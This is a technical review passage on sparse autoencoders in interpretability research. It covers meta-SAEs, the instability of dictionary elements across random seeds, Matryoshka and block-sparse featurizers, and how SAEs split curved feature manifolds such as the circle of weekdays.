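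To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions in a first SAE's dictionary instead of on a network's activations. It approximates each direction *Dᵢ* as a sum of a few more basic directions,

*Dᵢ* ≈ *a*₁*M*₁ + *a*₂*M*₂ + *a*₃*M*₃ + ….

One experiment broke down the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary into combinations of 2,304 meta-elements, with an average of four active for each direction. The element for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-elements for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. We would expect the last of these from absorption, since "Einstein" always starts with E. An element for rugby broke down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R.

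The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of an element's parts and asked which of five elements they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 elements, compared with 20% by guessing. The four wrong options were random elements, so the test, like labelling with random counterexamples, doesn't show whether the descriptions can separate similar elements. "Scientist" and "Germany" distinguish Einstein from a punctuation mark but not from Max Planck. Stronger evidence came from comparing the meta-elements with a directly trained dictionary of similar size. The two sets had similar directions, and replacing each meta-element with its closest counterpart made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate.

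The results from Leask and colleagues are good evidence that an element in a large dictionary is often not a single, indivisible feature. They are weaker evidence that "Einstein" is only the sum of its parts, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The unexplained variance may include what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Directions for related concepts can also overlap without the network building one concept from the others, as Kozlowski and Boutyline found for "beautiful" and "soft". The network could therefore have an Einstein feature as well as features for scientists and Germany.

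### The same data with a different seed

The remaining requirement is uniqueness. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 elements each on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order for both, and changed only the random seed that set the starting weights. Because the elements have no natural order, they used an algorithm to find the one-to-one matching between the two SAEs with the highest average cosine. They did this twice, once with the encoder's weights and once with the decoder's directions, and counted an element as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

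Only 42% of the elements were shared between training runs. For an SAE with about 131,000 elements on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the elements in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of the unshared elements had good labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, whose label scored 0.87 on detection. A single training run therefore misses elements that a researcher would consider worth reporting.

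The shared elements are hard to explain by chance, because in 768 dimensions the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with it, far below 0.7. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a universal list of what the model uses. That conclusion fits the evidence, but the recurring elements also suggest that training is responding to something in the network.

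Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual element recurs. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 elements each on layer 7 of GPT-2, then checked what share of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. They call an element stable if this share is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. The results depended on how the SAE enforces sparsity:

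| Type of SAE | Active elements per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK (keeps the *k* largest strengths) | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each element) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The older ReLU design is much more stable but less accurate. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues, who used small ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2, found close counterparts for 94% of elements between dictionaries of the same size. In the TopK setting, more training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8%.

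Absorption is probably not the main cause of seed dependence, because letting more elements be active at once reduced absorption in Chanin and colleagues' study but made dictionaries less repeatable in both seed studies. Adjusting sparsity to fix one problem may therefore make the other worse.

The unstable elements had little effect on the model. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for the unstable ones being active less often. Labels for unstable elements also mentioned fragments of words more often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the labels for stable elements.

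The unstable directions from one seed lay in a region of activation space that also accounted well for the unstable directions from other seeds, so they were not simply noise. Many pairs of directions span the same plane, just as we can describe a position on a map by north and east or by north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 features in arbitrary directions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly whatever the seed, but elements for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

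This shows that a shared region is enough to produce instability, but not that it does so in GPT-2. The unstable directions in GPT-2 effectively filled about 60% of the available dimensions (more than 450 of 768), and two unrelated regions of that size would also overlap considerably. If the explanation is right, some parts of the network contain reproducible structure with no particular set of directions to find, such as a curved feature that several elements cover together. Seed dependence would then be evidence against counting those individual directions as features, but not against the structure they belong to.

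### Dictionaries with random parts

Recurrence matters because other tests are easy to pass. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 elements and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

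When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a closely related method, recovered three out of 3,200. The researchers had put the features there in both cases, so any feature missing from a list existed but wasn't found. These failures also show that accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right features.

Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with three restricted versions on real activations from Gemma 2 2B, where nobody knows the correct features. The first version kept its decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, and the second did the same with its encoder weights. The third, called "soft-frozen", let each decoder direction change as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at or above 0.8.

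The soft-frozen SAEs scored close to the normal ones: 0.87 versus 0.90 on automated labelling, 0.69 versus 0.72 on detecting a concept with a single element, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on editing. The editing test checks, for example, whether researchers can change the country that the model associates with Paris while it still says people there speak French. In reconstruction, a soft-frozen SAE explained 79% of the variance and a normal one 85%.

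Soft-frozen directions aren't random, because training can move each one a long way towards something useful. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting value *r* allows any direction of the form 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*, where *u* is a unit vector perpendicular to *r*. Such a direction has a cosine of 0.6 with *u*, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The completely frozen decoder is a fairer test of random directions. It explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the normal SAE, and scored 0.57–0.62 on editing, compared with 0.72–0.74. Its score for detecting concepts stayed close to normal, but this version could still learn which inputs should activate each direction.

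The labelling test also used random passages as counterexamples, so a rough label was enough to score well. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Recurrence is a useful additional check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the labels could still score well, but the share of stable elements fell sharply.

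### Hidden polysemanticity and redundancy

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define a good list of features before measuring anything. In their ideal list, concepts and elements correspond one to one, which gives four requirements: each element represents one concept, no two elements represent the same concept, every concept has an element, and every element is used. A fifth requirement is that only a few elements are active on any input, so that people can follow the resulting explanation.

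An average over all elements can hide failures, because a few elements do much of the work. Zhang and Wang measure an element's dominance on an input as its share of the total strength,

ρᵢ = |*z*ᵢ| / (|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …).

An element's dominance is its share of the total strength, so three elements with strengths 6, 3 and 1 have dominances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active elements, out of thousands, contributed 7.8% of the total strength. Zhang and Wang therefore rank elements by average dominance and test each quarter of the ranking separately.

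Zhang and Wang's test of labels also addresses a gap in earlier tests. Suppose an element is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, both rare. A random sample of text may include neither, in which case a label that mentions only Socrates would look perfect. They instead show a language model three passages, taken from the low, middle and high parts of the element's activation range, and ask it to rank them using the label. Guessing gives the right order one time in six.

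Across more than 600 SAEs, the model ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of dictionary elements and 64.1% of the time for the rest. About 65% of the SAEs showed a gap in this direction. The gap is statistically clear but small, and two of the seven designs, Gated and JumpReLU, showed no significant difference. These results support a modest tendency for dominant elements to have less precise labels, but not the stronger claim that the dominant part of a typical dictionary is uninterpretable.

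The dominant quarter also contained more duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of elements whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, dominant elements belonged to 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average active element.

For example, in a dictionary for Pythia 160M, one element was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "their" and "whose". In a sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times, so their lists of examples would look quite different. But their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on its output. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. It differs from absorption, in which a general element is inactive in some cases where specific ones activate instead, because in sharding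 neither element has to be the general one.

These are two features if we classify them by their inputs, but close to being one if we classify them by their effects. The framework can't be used to determine which description is right until someone decides how finely to divide the concepts. Zhang and Wang accept that their requirements apply to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail, and nobody has the complete set for a language model. Their findings show that dictionaries fall short of a one-to-one list, but don't settle whether a network has such a list.

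### Choosing a size or keeping several

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task rather than looking for a single correct dictionary. In their tests, they used one element to detect concepts in eight datasets, including the sentiment of product reviews and the language of a text, and the effect of dictionary size varied between datasets. On a test of removing one concept without damaging others, larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not at every step. Choosing the size by task can therefore improve results on that task, but the researchers offer no rule for picking it in advance. The original problem also remains, because an element's neighbours still depend on the chosen size.

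Another reply is to train general and specific elements together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the elements in one dictionary and require the first *m*₁ of them to rebuild the activation without help, then the first *m*₂, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The main part of the loss is the sum

‖*h* − *ĥ*₁‖² + ‖*h* − *ĥ*₂‖² + …,

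where *ĥ*₁ uses only the first *m*₁ elements, *ĥ*₂ the first *m*₂, and so on. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls.

The word "short" shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "starts with S" element, *s*, and the activation is *s* + *t*. If the element is active at strength 1, the smallest dictionary misses only *t*, and its squared error is 1. If the element is inactive because a later one has absorbed its role, the smallest dictionary misses both parts, and the error rises to 2. Training therefore penalizes absorption in a way that an ordinary SAE's training doesn't.

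Bussmann and colleagues compared an ordinary SAE with a Matryoshka SAE on artificial features arranged in a tree, where each specific feature occurred only with its parent. In the ordinary SAE, the elements for general features were inactive when those for specific features were active, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the original features with little overlap. They also trained ordinary SAEs of increasing size on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 elements, one was active on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000, the corresponding element was inactive on "Lily", which had its own element.

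On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption than ordinary ones and did better at detecting concepts and at removing chosen ones, though their reconstructions were slightly less accurate. Their results also often held steady or improved as dictionaries grew, while other designs' results got worse. This is good evidence that part of the problem came from the training objective rather than the network, but the tests of absorption cover a narrow range of concepts. *Tree SAE* (2026), on a more recent hierarchical design, still measures absorption and splitting with the first letters of words, and few concepts have such a clear list of members.

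Nesting has not been shown to give a unique list of features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same elements across training runs or sparsity levels. Matryoshka SAEs were among the three designs that recovered only 7–9% of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial features, but those features occurred independently, so there was no hierarchy for a nested design to exploit. Zhang and Wang also found in their tests that the dominant elements of Matryoshka SAEs had less precise labels than the rest.

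To reduce the effect of the random seed, Gerasimov and colleagues pool the elements from several training runs, remove near-duplicates, keep the elements most likely to recur and briefly train a new SAE that starts from them. The new dictionaries contained far fewer unstable elements and explained nearly as much variance as a normal SAE. But checking for recurrence does not detect absorption. If the training objective makes "starts with S" inactive on "short" in every run, the element with that gap will count as stable, and pooling will keep it.

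## When one feature is spread over many dictionary elements

An SAE can describe one curved feature with many different sets of dictionary elements, which may be one reason dictionaries differ between training runs. The circle of weekdays, for example, needs several elements, and the training objective doesn't reward keeping them together. A researcher who labels them one at a time may never notice that they belong to the same feature.

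### Two codes for one circle

On the weekday circle of radius 1, Monday is at (1, 0) and Friday is at about (−0.90, −0.43). An SAE's strengths can't be negative, so two perpendicular elements can rebuild only the points in the quarter of the plane between them. Four elements, pointing along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), can rebuild every point. Friday, for example, is about 0.90 times the (−1, 0) element plus 0.43 times the (0, −1) element.

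Another SAE might have seven elements, each pointing at one day, and rebuild Friday with the Friday element at strength 1. Both codes reconstruct all seven days exactly, but the seven-element code has a lower sparsity penalty. Its total strength is always 1, for a penalty of λ, while the four-element code has a total strength of 1.33 on Friday and an average of 1.27 over the week, for an average penalty of about 1.27λ. If the dictionary has enough elements, the penalty therefore favours one element per day.

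The seven elements are also easier to label. The west element is active from Wednesday to Saturday, and those examples give little hint that it is one coordinate of a circle. But a list of seven separate elements doesn't show the circle either, and it has no element for the times between days. To rebuild the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday, the SAE has to use both elements at strength 0.55. If only one element can be active, the closest reconstruction is Monday at 0.90, with a squared error of 0.19.

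### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, name these ways of covering a manifold. They treat an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds, and ask which elements an SAE uses for each manifold. That depends on *k*, the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the manifold. A circle has one coordinate, the angle, but *k* = 2 because the circle lies in a plane. A helix also has one coordinate, but it extends through three dimensions, so *k* = 3.

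- In capture, a fixed group *G* of at most *k* elements rebuilds every point on the manifold.
- In shattering, each element covers its own region, and moving along the manifold switches one element off and the next one on.
- In dilution, many elements cover overlapping regions, several are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

Capture has a precise definition. For every activation *h* on the manifold,

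‖*h* − (the sum over *i* in *G* of *z*ᵢ(*h*)*D*ᵢ)‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the error that the researcher is willing to accept. The weekday code with seven elements is an example of shattering. For dilution, imagine 20 elements spaced around the circle, each active over a stretch three days long, so that eight or nine are active at any time.

The four-element code nearly meets the definition of capture, which allows only two elements for a circle. Two would be enough if their strengths could be negative, but strengths in an ordinary SAE can't be, so it needs a separate element for each end of an axis.

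### When accurate reconstruction implies capture

Bhalla and colleagues prove that good reconstruction leads to capture under certain conditions. Suppose that a manifold lies in a flat *k*-dimensional subspace, once we have subtracted any constant offset. The theorem then requires that:

- some group *G* of exactly *k* elements spans the same subspace;
- the cosine between any two elements in the dictionary is at most μ in size, where μ < 1/(2*k* − 1);
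- the SAE rebuilds every point on the manifold with an error of at most δ.

If all three hold, *G* captures the manifold with an error of at most a constant times δ. The constant depends on μ and *k*, and in the proof it grows without limit as μ approaches 1/(2*k* − 1).

The second condition is hard to meet because it requires the cosine between every two dictionary elements to be below 1/3 in absolute value for a circle, and below 1/5 for a helix. Zhang and Wang found many pairs with cosines of at least 0.7 in real dictionaries. Both weekday codes also fail, since neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62 in one, and east and west have a cosine of −1 in the other.

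The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure that repeatedly picks the element that best matches whatever is still missing. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that a real encoder works differently. The theorem therefore describes a favourable case, in which the right group already exists and nothing else in the dictionary resembles it. It gives no reason to expect training to produce such a group.

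### Forty-eight known manifolds

To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 manifolds: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed each manifold in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and scaled all of them to the same typical size so that large ones wouldn't dominate training. Each of the two million training points was the sum of contributions from four manifolds and a tiny amount of noise.

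The researchers then trained TopK SAEs with 512 elements, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. To score how well an SAE captured a manifold, they chose a few elements whose directions best covered it, kept only those elements' strengths, and measured how much of the manifold's contribution they could rebuild. Scores were highest with about four active elements. When fewer were active, unrelated manifolds shared elements, and each manifold was split among several groups. When many more were active, the SAEs diluted the manifolds.

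The peak at four is evidence that the number of active elements strongly affects how an SAE divides up a manifold, even when the manifold itself doesn't change. It doesn't show that those SAEs fully captured the manifolds. Four manifolds chosen at random need about ten coordinates between them, so an SAE with four active elements can't give each manifold all of its coordinates at once.

### Years and weekdays in Llama

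Bhalla and colleagues ran a similar test on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using sets of prompts in which one quantity varied, such as temperature, age, year or colour code. They trained five types of SAE (ReLU with a penalty on strengths, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on 500 million tokens, and analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

None of the five types of SAE captured the manifolds compactly. As the researchers added elements, the reconstruction of each manifold kept improving well after there were more elements than the manifold had dimensions. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds, meaning that they spread each one over more elements than it needs.

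Researchers plotted how strongly the ten most relevant elements in each SAE responded to different calendar years. The curves rose and fell smoothly and overlapped. Some elements carried information about the decade, while others responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years. A last-digit element groups 1913 with 1903 and 1923, and a decade element groups it with 1912 and 1914. A label based on either element alone would therefore give 1913 the wrong neighbours, or at least an incomplete set.

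The researchers also compared the SAEs with each other. The elements' directions matched poorly between SAEs, as expected from the studies of random seeds, but their activity matched closely for points on a single manifold. Some of this agreement is inevitable, since any two accurate reconstructions must preserve the manifold's shape. Still, it shows that two dictionaries with few elements in common can represent the same arrangement of days or years.

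### How many elements a manifold can use up

If one manifold can occupy dozens of elements, a larger dictionary might spend its extra elements on manifolds it already covers and miss rarer concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. They assume that each element serves only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. The loss then separates into one term per feature,

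total loss = *p*₁*L*₁(*n*₁) + *p*₂*L*₂(*n*₂) + …,

where *p*ᵢ is how often feature *i* is active, *n*ᵢ is the number of elements it gets, and *L*ᵢ is the loss that remains. The *n*ᵢ add up to the size of the dictionary, *N*.

Suppose a manifold is active in 10% of the text, and one more dictionary element would lower its loss there by 0.001. The total training loss would fall by 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. A concept that appears once in 100,000 tokens might have no element yet, and giving it one might lower its loss there by 0.9. That would reduce the total by only 0.000009, so adding another element to the manifold lowers the total loss more.

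To find the long-run trend, Michaud and colleagues assume that the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+α) and that *n* elements leave a loss proportional to *n*^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of features that the SAE finds grows in proportion to *N*. If β is smaller, it grows only as

*N*^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million elements found just three million features.

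Those values of α and β are plausible. Michaud and colleagues estimated an α of 0.5 to 0.7 from how often elements are active in Gemma Scope, though absorption and splitting could distort that estimate. They measured a β of about 0.05 on the surfaces of artificial spheres in six to eight dimensions, where every point was the same distance from the origin. When they also varied the distance, as features in real networks vary in intensity, the loss stopped falling at about two elements per dimension, which for a circle is the four-element code of east, north, west and south.

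The weekday circle suggests an explanation. A ReLU encoder compares a weighted sum with a fixed threshold. If intensities range from 0.5 to 2, a strong Tuesday has a projection of 1.25 onto Monday's direction and a weak Monday only 0.5, so any threshold low enough to detect the weak Monday also admits the strong Tuesday. A TopK SAE compares elements with each other instead, and if it has no biases, lengthening an activation doesn't change which element is strongest. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, so the early plateau may not occur in TopK SAEs.

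Michaud and colleagues also looked for crowding in real dictionaries, since elements that finely divide a low-dimensional manifold should have neighbours with cosines close to 1. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, only a few elements had neighbours with cosines above 0.97, and in the one dictionary they checked, those neighbours were never active in 250 million tokens. More elements had close neighbours in an SAE for InceptionV1, but these could be duplicates. They leave open whether real SAEs waste elements on this scale. The dilution in Llama doesn't answer this question either, because a manifold can use more elements than it has dimensions without taking up most of the dictionary.

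### Grouping elements by joint activity

If an SAE spreads a feature over many elements, researchers may still be able to find the group. Engels and colleagues grouped elements by cosine similarity and found the circles of days and months. Their method suits a circle with one element per day, because neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62 and a chain of neighbours links all seven. It would fail on the four-element code, where every pair of elements is perpendicular or opposite. In general, the angle between two elements doesn't show whether they describe the same manifold.

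Bhalla and colleagues group elements by when they are active, using the Ising model, which physicists devised to study magnets. They set *s*ᵢ to +1 if element *i* is active on a token and −1 if it isn't, and fit the probability of each on-off pattern as

P(*s*) ∝ exp(the sum over pairs of *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + the sum over elements of *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ).

Here *h*ᵢ reflects how often element *i* is active overall, and the coupling *J*ᵢⱼ describes the direct link between elements *i* and *j*. If two elements have a coupling of 1, *h* = 0 and no links to any others, they are in the same state about 7.4 (*e*²) times as often as they are in different states. If their coupling is zero, knowing the state of one doesn't help us predict the state of the other once we know the states of all the rest.

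Couplings are more informative than simple correlations. Elements for rain and for umbrellas might be active together only because both accompany an element for weather reports. The Ising model can trace that correlation to the weather-report element. But it can only do this for things the dictionary represents. Without an element for weather reports, the rain and umbrella elements will still appear directly linked.

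The sign of the couplings shows how the SAE has divided a manifold. Couplings are positive under capture, where the elements are active together, negative under shattering, where they exclude each other, and mixed under dilution. The four-element code complicates this scheme because east and west can never be active together, even though they describe the same axis. Bhalla and colleagues avoid part of this problem by searching for sets of elements with strong couplings of either sign. They then check that each set's activity varies in only a few dimensions.

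Researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine elements from a Llama dictionary, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one element is active given that another is, separated the three groups most clearly. Cosine similarity and the correlation between activation strengths failed to separate them. The test was small, and the elements were chosen with their groups already known. The simpler measure would also miss a perfectly shattered circle, because its elements are never active together.

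The researchers applied the method without labels to a whole BatchTopK dictionary for Llama. It found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and one they hadn't looked for, which represents uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing. They don't report how many of the other groups were meaningless.

Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of analysis "a workaround, not a solution". Elements that respond to several things blur the pattern of joint activity. Dilution, which Bhalla and colleagues found to be the usual case, produces the least distinct groups. It is also hard to tell whether rare elements exclude each other. Two unrelated elements that are each active on one token in 1,000 are active together only about once in a million tokens, so it takes many millions of tokens to tell mutual exclusion from rarity.

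### Dictionary elements and populations of neurons

Neuroscientists have long known that many cells with overlapping responses can together represent one quantity. In the hippocampus, each place cell is active in one part of an animal's surroundings, and the cells active together indicate where the animal is. In the visual cortex, different neurons respond most strongly to edges at different angles. The quantity is easier to read from the whole population than from any one cell, just as equal strengths on the Monday and Tuesday elements indicate a time halfway between the two days.

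Bhalla and colleagues compare the overlapping curves for years with the response curves of place cells, which helps explain why an element can look imprecise alone and still contribute to an accurate code. But dictionary elements belong to a tool that researchers fitted to the network afterwards, whereas place cells are part of the brain itself. An SAE can have an element for the last digit of a year even if Llama has no unit for it. The overlapping elements therefore show how the SAE covers the manifold, but showing that Llama uses a population code would require evidence from the network's own units.

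Such evidence exists for InceptionV1, whose curve detectors are the network's own neurons.

### Making the group the unit

Instead of looking for groups after training, researchers can build them into the dictionary. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace each single direction with a block of *b* directions. In their block-sparse featurizers, an activation is a sum of contributions from a few blocks,

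*h* ≈ *D*₁*z*₁ + *D*₂*z*₂ + *D*₃*z*₃ + …,

where each *z*ᵍ is now a list of *b* numbers and most of the lists are zero. An ordinary SAE is roughly the case where *b* = 1, except that the numbers in a block can be negative.

One block with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can represent the whole weekday circle. Friday is *z* = (−0.90, −0.43), and the other days use the same block with different values of *z*. As with Olah's rays, the length of *z* gives the intensity and its direction gives the day. The axes within a block are arbitrary, because we can rotate them and adjust *z* to match. Fel and colleagues therefore read positions from the principal components of the block's contributions.

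The three versions of the method differ in how they choose the active blocks:

- The vanilla version uses a free linear encoder and keeps the *k* blocks with the longest *z*.
- The Grassmannian version does the same but makes the directions within each block perpendicular and reuses them as the encoder.
- The Group Lasso version shortens every block by a threshold θ, multiplying *z* by 1 − θ/‖*z*‖, and removes any block shorter than θ.

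With θ = 0.2, the Group Lasso version shortens Friday from length 1 to 0.8 without changing its direction. A ReLU on each coordinate would have removed Friday, because both its coordinates are negative. All three versions treat a short *z* as a sign that the concept is absent. This works for a circle around the origin, but on a line through the origin, the concept would seem weak or absent at the middle values.

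Larger blocks always improve reconstruction, so Fel and colleagues needed another way to choose the block size *b*. They counted the bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy, including those needed to identify which blocks or directions are active. For example, picking one of ten two-direction blocks takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while picking any two of the same 20 directions takes log₂ 190, or about 7.6 bits. On activations from the image model DINOv3, blocks needed fewer bits in total than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level they tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions needed the fewest.

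They also measured how many dimensions the blocks used by dividing the total variance in a block by the variance along its strongest direction. The average was about three, even when blocks had room for 16. The measure can understate the number of dimensions because it gives little weight to weaker directions. In InceptionV1, a single block covered curves at every orientation, with 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance in three separate planes. If the variance in the first plane is split evenly, the measure gives about 3.4 for this block, which uses at least six dimensions.

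As a curve's orientation goes through 360 degrees, the position in that block circles once in the first plane, twice in the second and three times in the third. The second plane therefore can't distinguish a curve from the same curve turned by 180 degrees, which would explain why some families of curve-detecting neurons repeat every 180 degrees. If the dictionary had separate elements for different orientations, a researcher would have had no single feature in which to look for these patterns.

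### Where blocks improve on single directions

The clearest measurements come from artificial data. Fel and colleagues matched each known manifold to the one block that best predicted its presence, and found that the block explained 93% to 97% of the manifold's variance. A TopK SAE explained about 53%, but the test favoured blocks because a single SAE element can't cover a circle or a sphere.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) made a fairer comparison by grouping the SAE's elements after training. It used 64 straight lines and 64 curved manifolds, in one dataset where features occurred independently and another where some tended to occur together. The table shows the average share of variance that the best block, element or group explained.

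| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single elements | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped using the principal components of its strengths | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Grassmannian blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping dictionary elements recovered much of what single elements had missed. It did worse when features occurred together, as we would expect of methods that rely on elements being active together, but co-occurring features did not affect the blocks.

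Features can still split across blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten dictionaries with different random seeds. A single block nearly always recovered each line, sphere, helix or torus, but the other shapes sometimes needed two, which covered nearly perpendicular parts of the same manifold. Splitting occurred even with exactly as many blocks as features, and every feature split when the researchers allowed eight active blocks for four active features. The opposite error also occurred, with a single three-dimensional block covering up to three unrelated straight-line features. The researchers tried to prevent this by mixing blocks of different sizes, but features ended up in blocks of the wrong size during training and could not move later.

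Their remedy for splitting allows only the stronger of two overlapping blocks to be active on a given input. If two blocks overlap heavily, the one that has been stronger more often keeps the feature permanently. With this change, the share of manifolds in the correlated dataset that a block recovered well rose from 77% to 90%. The researchers report this improvement only for artificial data. When they trained ordinary block dictionaries on DINOv3 and CLIP, which matches images with text, most features were still split, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect on the model.

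Fel and colleagues' evidence from real models also comes from images. In DINOv3, the best single block for detecting a type of object was more accurate than the best SAE element. Blocks also gave smoother maps of where a concept appears in a picture. One block followed the amount of sunlight across renderings of different objects, although the researchers found it by searching for blocks that varied with the lighting. In the image generator SDXL, they moved the activation to different positions within a block and produced a range of pretzels, hats and cups of coffee. This shows that the position within a block affects the output, but the researchers did not measure whether SAE elements would have given less control. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares blocks with SAEs in models that control robots from images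 and instructions, and reports that blocks better describe the geometry of the models' computations.

A block can also hold a mixture of concepts, because the training objective doesn't specify which variation belongs together. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, use outlines of labelled objects in photographs to guide the blocks during training. They trained dictionaries of 75 blocks on DINOv3, then asked language models whether pairs of the image patches that most strongly activated each block shared a specific meaning. On average, 93% of the pairs did, compared with 68% for blocks that had the same training on object labels but neither the guided starting directions nor the adaptive weighting of the losses. The benefit extended to types of object left out of the guidance, where one chosen block detected 66% of the image crops containing the object, compared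 with 59%.

The first of these tests uses only the strongest examples, which can make a label look more accurate than it is. The guidance also relies on people to decide which objects count as separate concepts, so researchers can't use it alone to find the right list of features.

None of this shows that blocks would fix the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language and video poorly, for the same reason that single directions suit curved features poorly. They expect hierarchical, overlapping or time-dependent representations to need other kinds of units.

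## Codes that have no single list of parts

Researchers who group dictionary elements or train them in blocks assume there is one correct way to divide an activation into parts. A thought experiment that interpretability researchers have debated shows how a network could violate this assumption even if all its features were single directions.

### Animals and their attributes

A hypothetical language model stores a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional subspace. The dimensions represent attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal's direction is a combination of them. Some of its circuits (connected units that do one job together) read the direction for a particular animal, such as "elephant" or "parrot", to look up facts about it. Other circuits read the direction for an attribute. One might connect furry animals with allergies, while another uses the size direction for elephants,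 houses and economies.

A version with three attributes and four animals is enough to show the problem. Let 1 mean above average and −1 below average:

| Animal | Size | Furriness | Tameness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Llama | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squirrel | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Goldfish | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A circuit for facts about elephants can multiply the three coordinates by 1/3, −1/3 and −1/3 and add the results. This gives 1 for the elephant and −1/3 for every other animal, and a ReLU turns the −1/3 into zero. Similar weights pick out each of the other animals. A circuit that works out whether an animal would fit in a car needs only the first coordinate. The network therefore uses seven variables, each of which it can read linearly from the same three numbers.

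We can write the elephant's activation as "elephant" at strength 1, or as size at 1, furriness at −1 and tameness at −1. Each description is complete on its own, so adding them gives (2, −2, −2), twice the activation. A dictionary could include all seven directions and halve their strengths, but those strengths would no longer match what the circuits read. The elephant circuit reads 1, but a diagram of its inputs would show half of that coming from "elephant" and a sixth from each of the three attributes.

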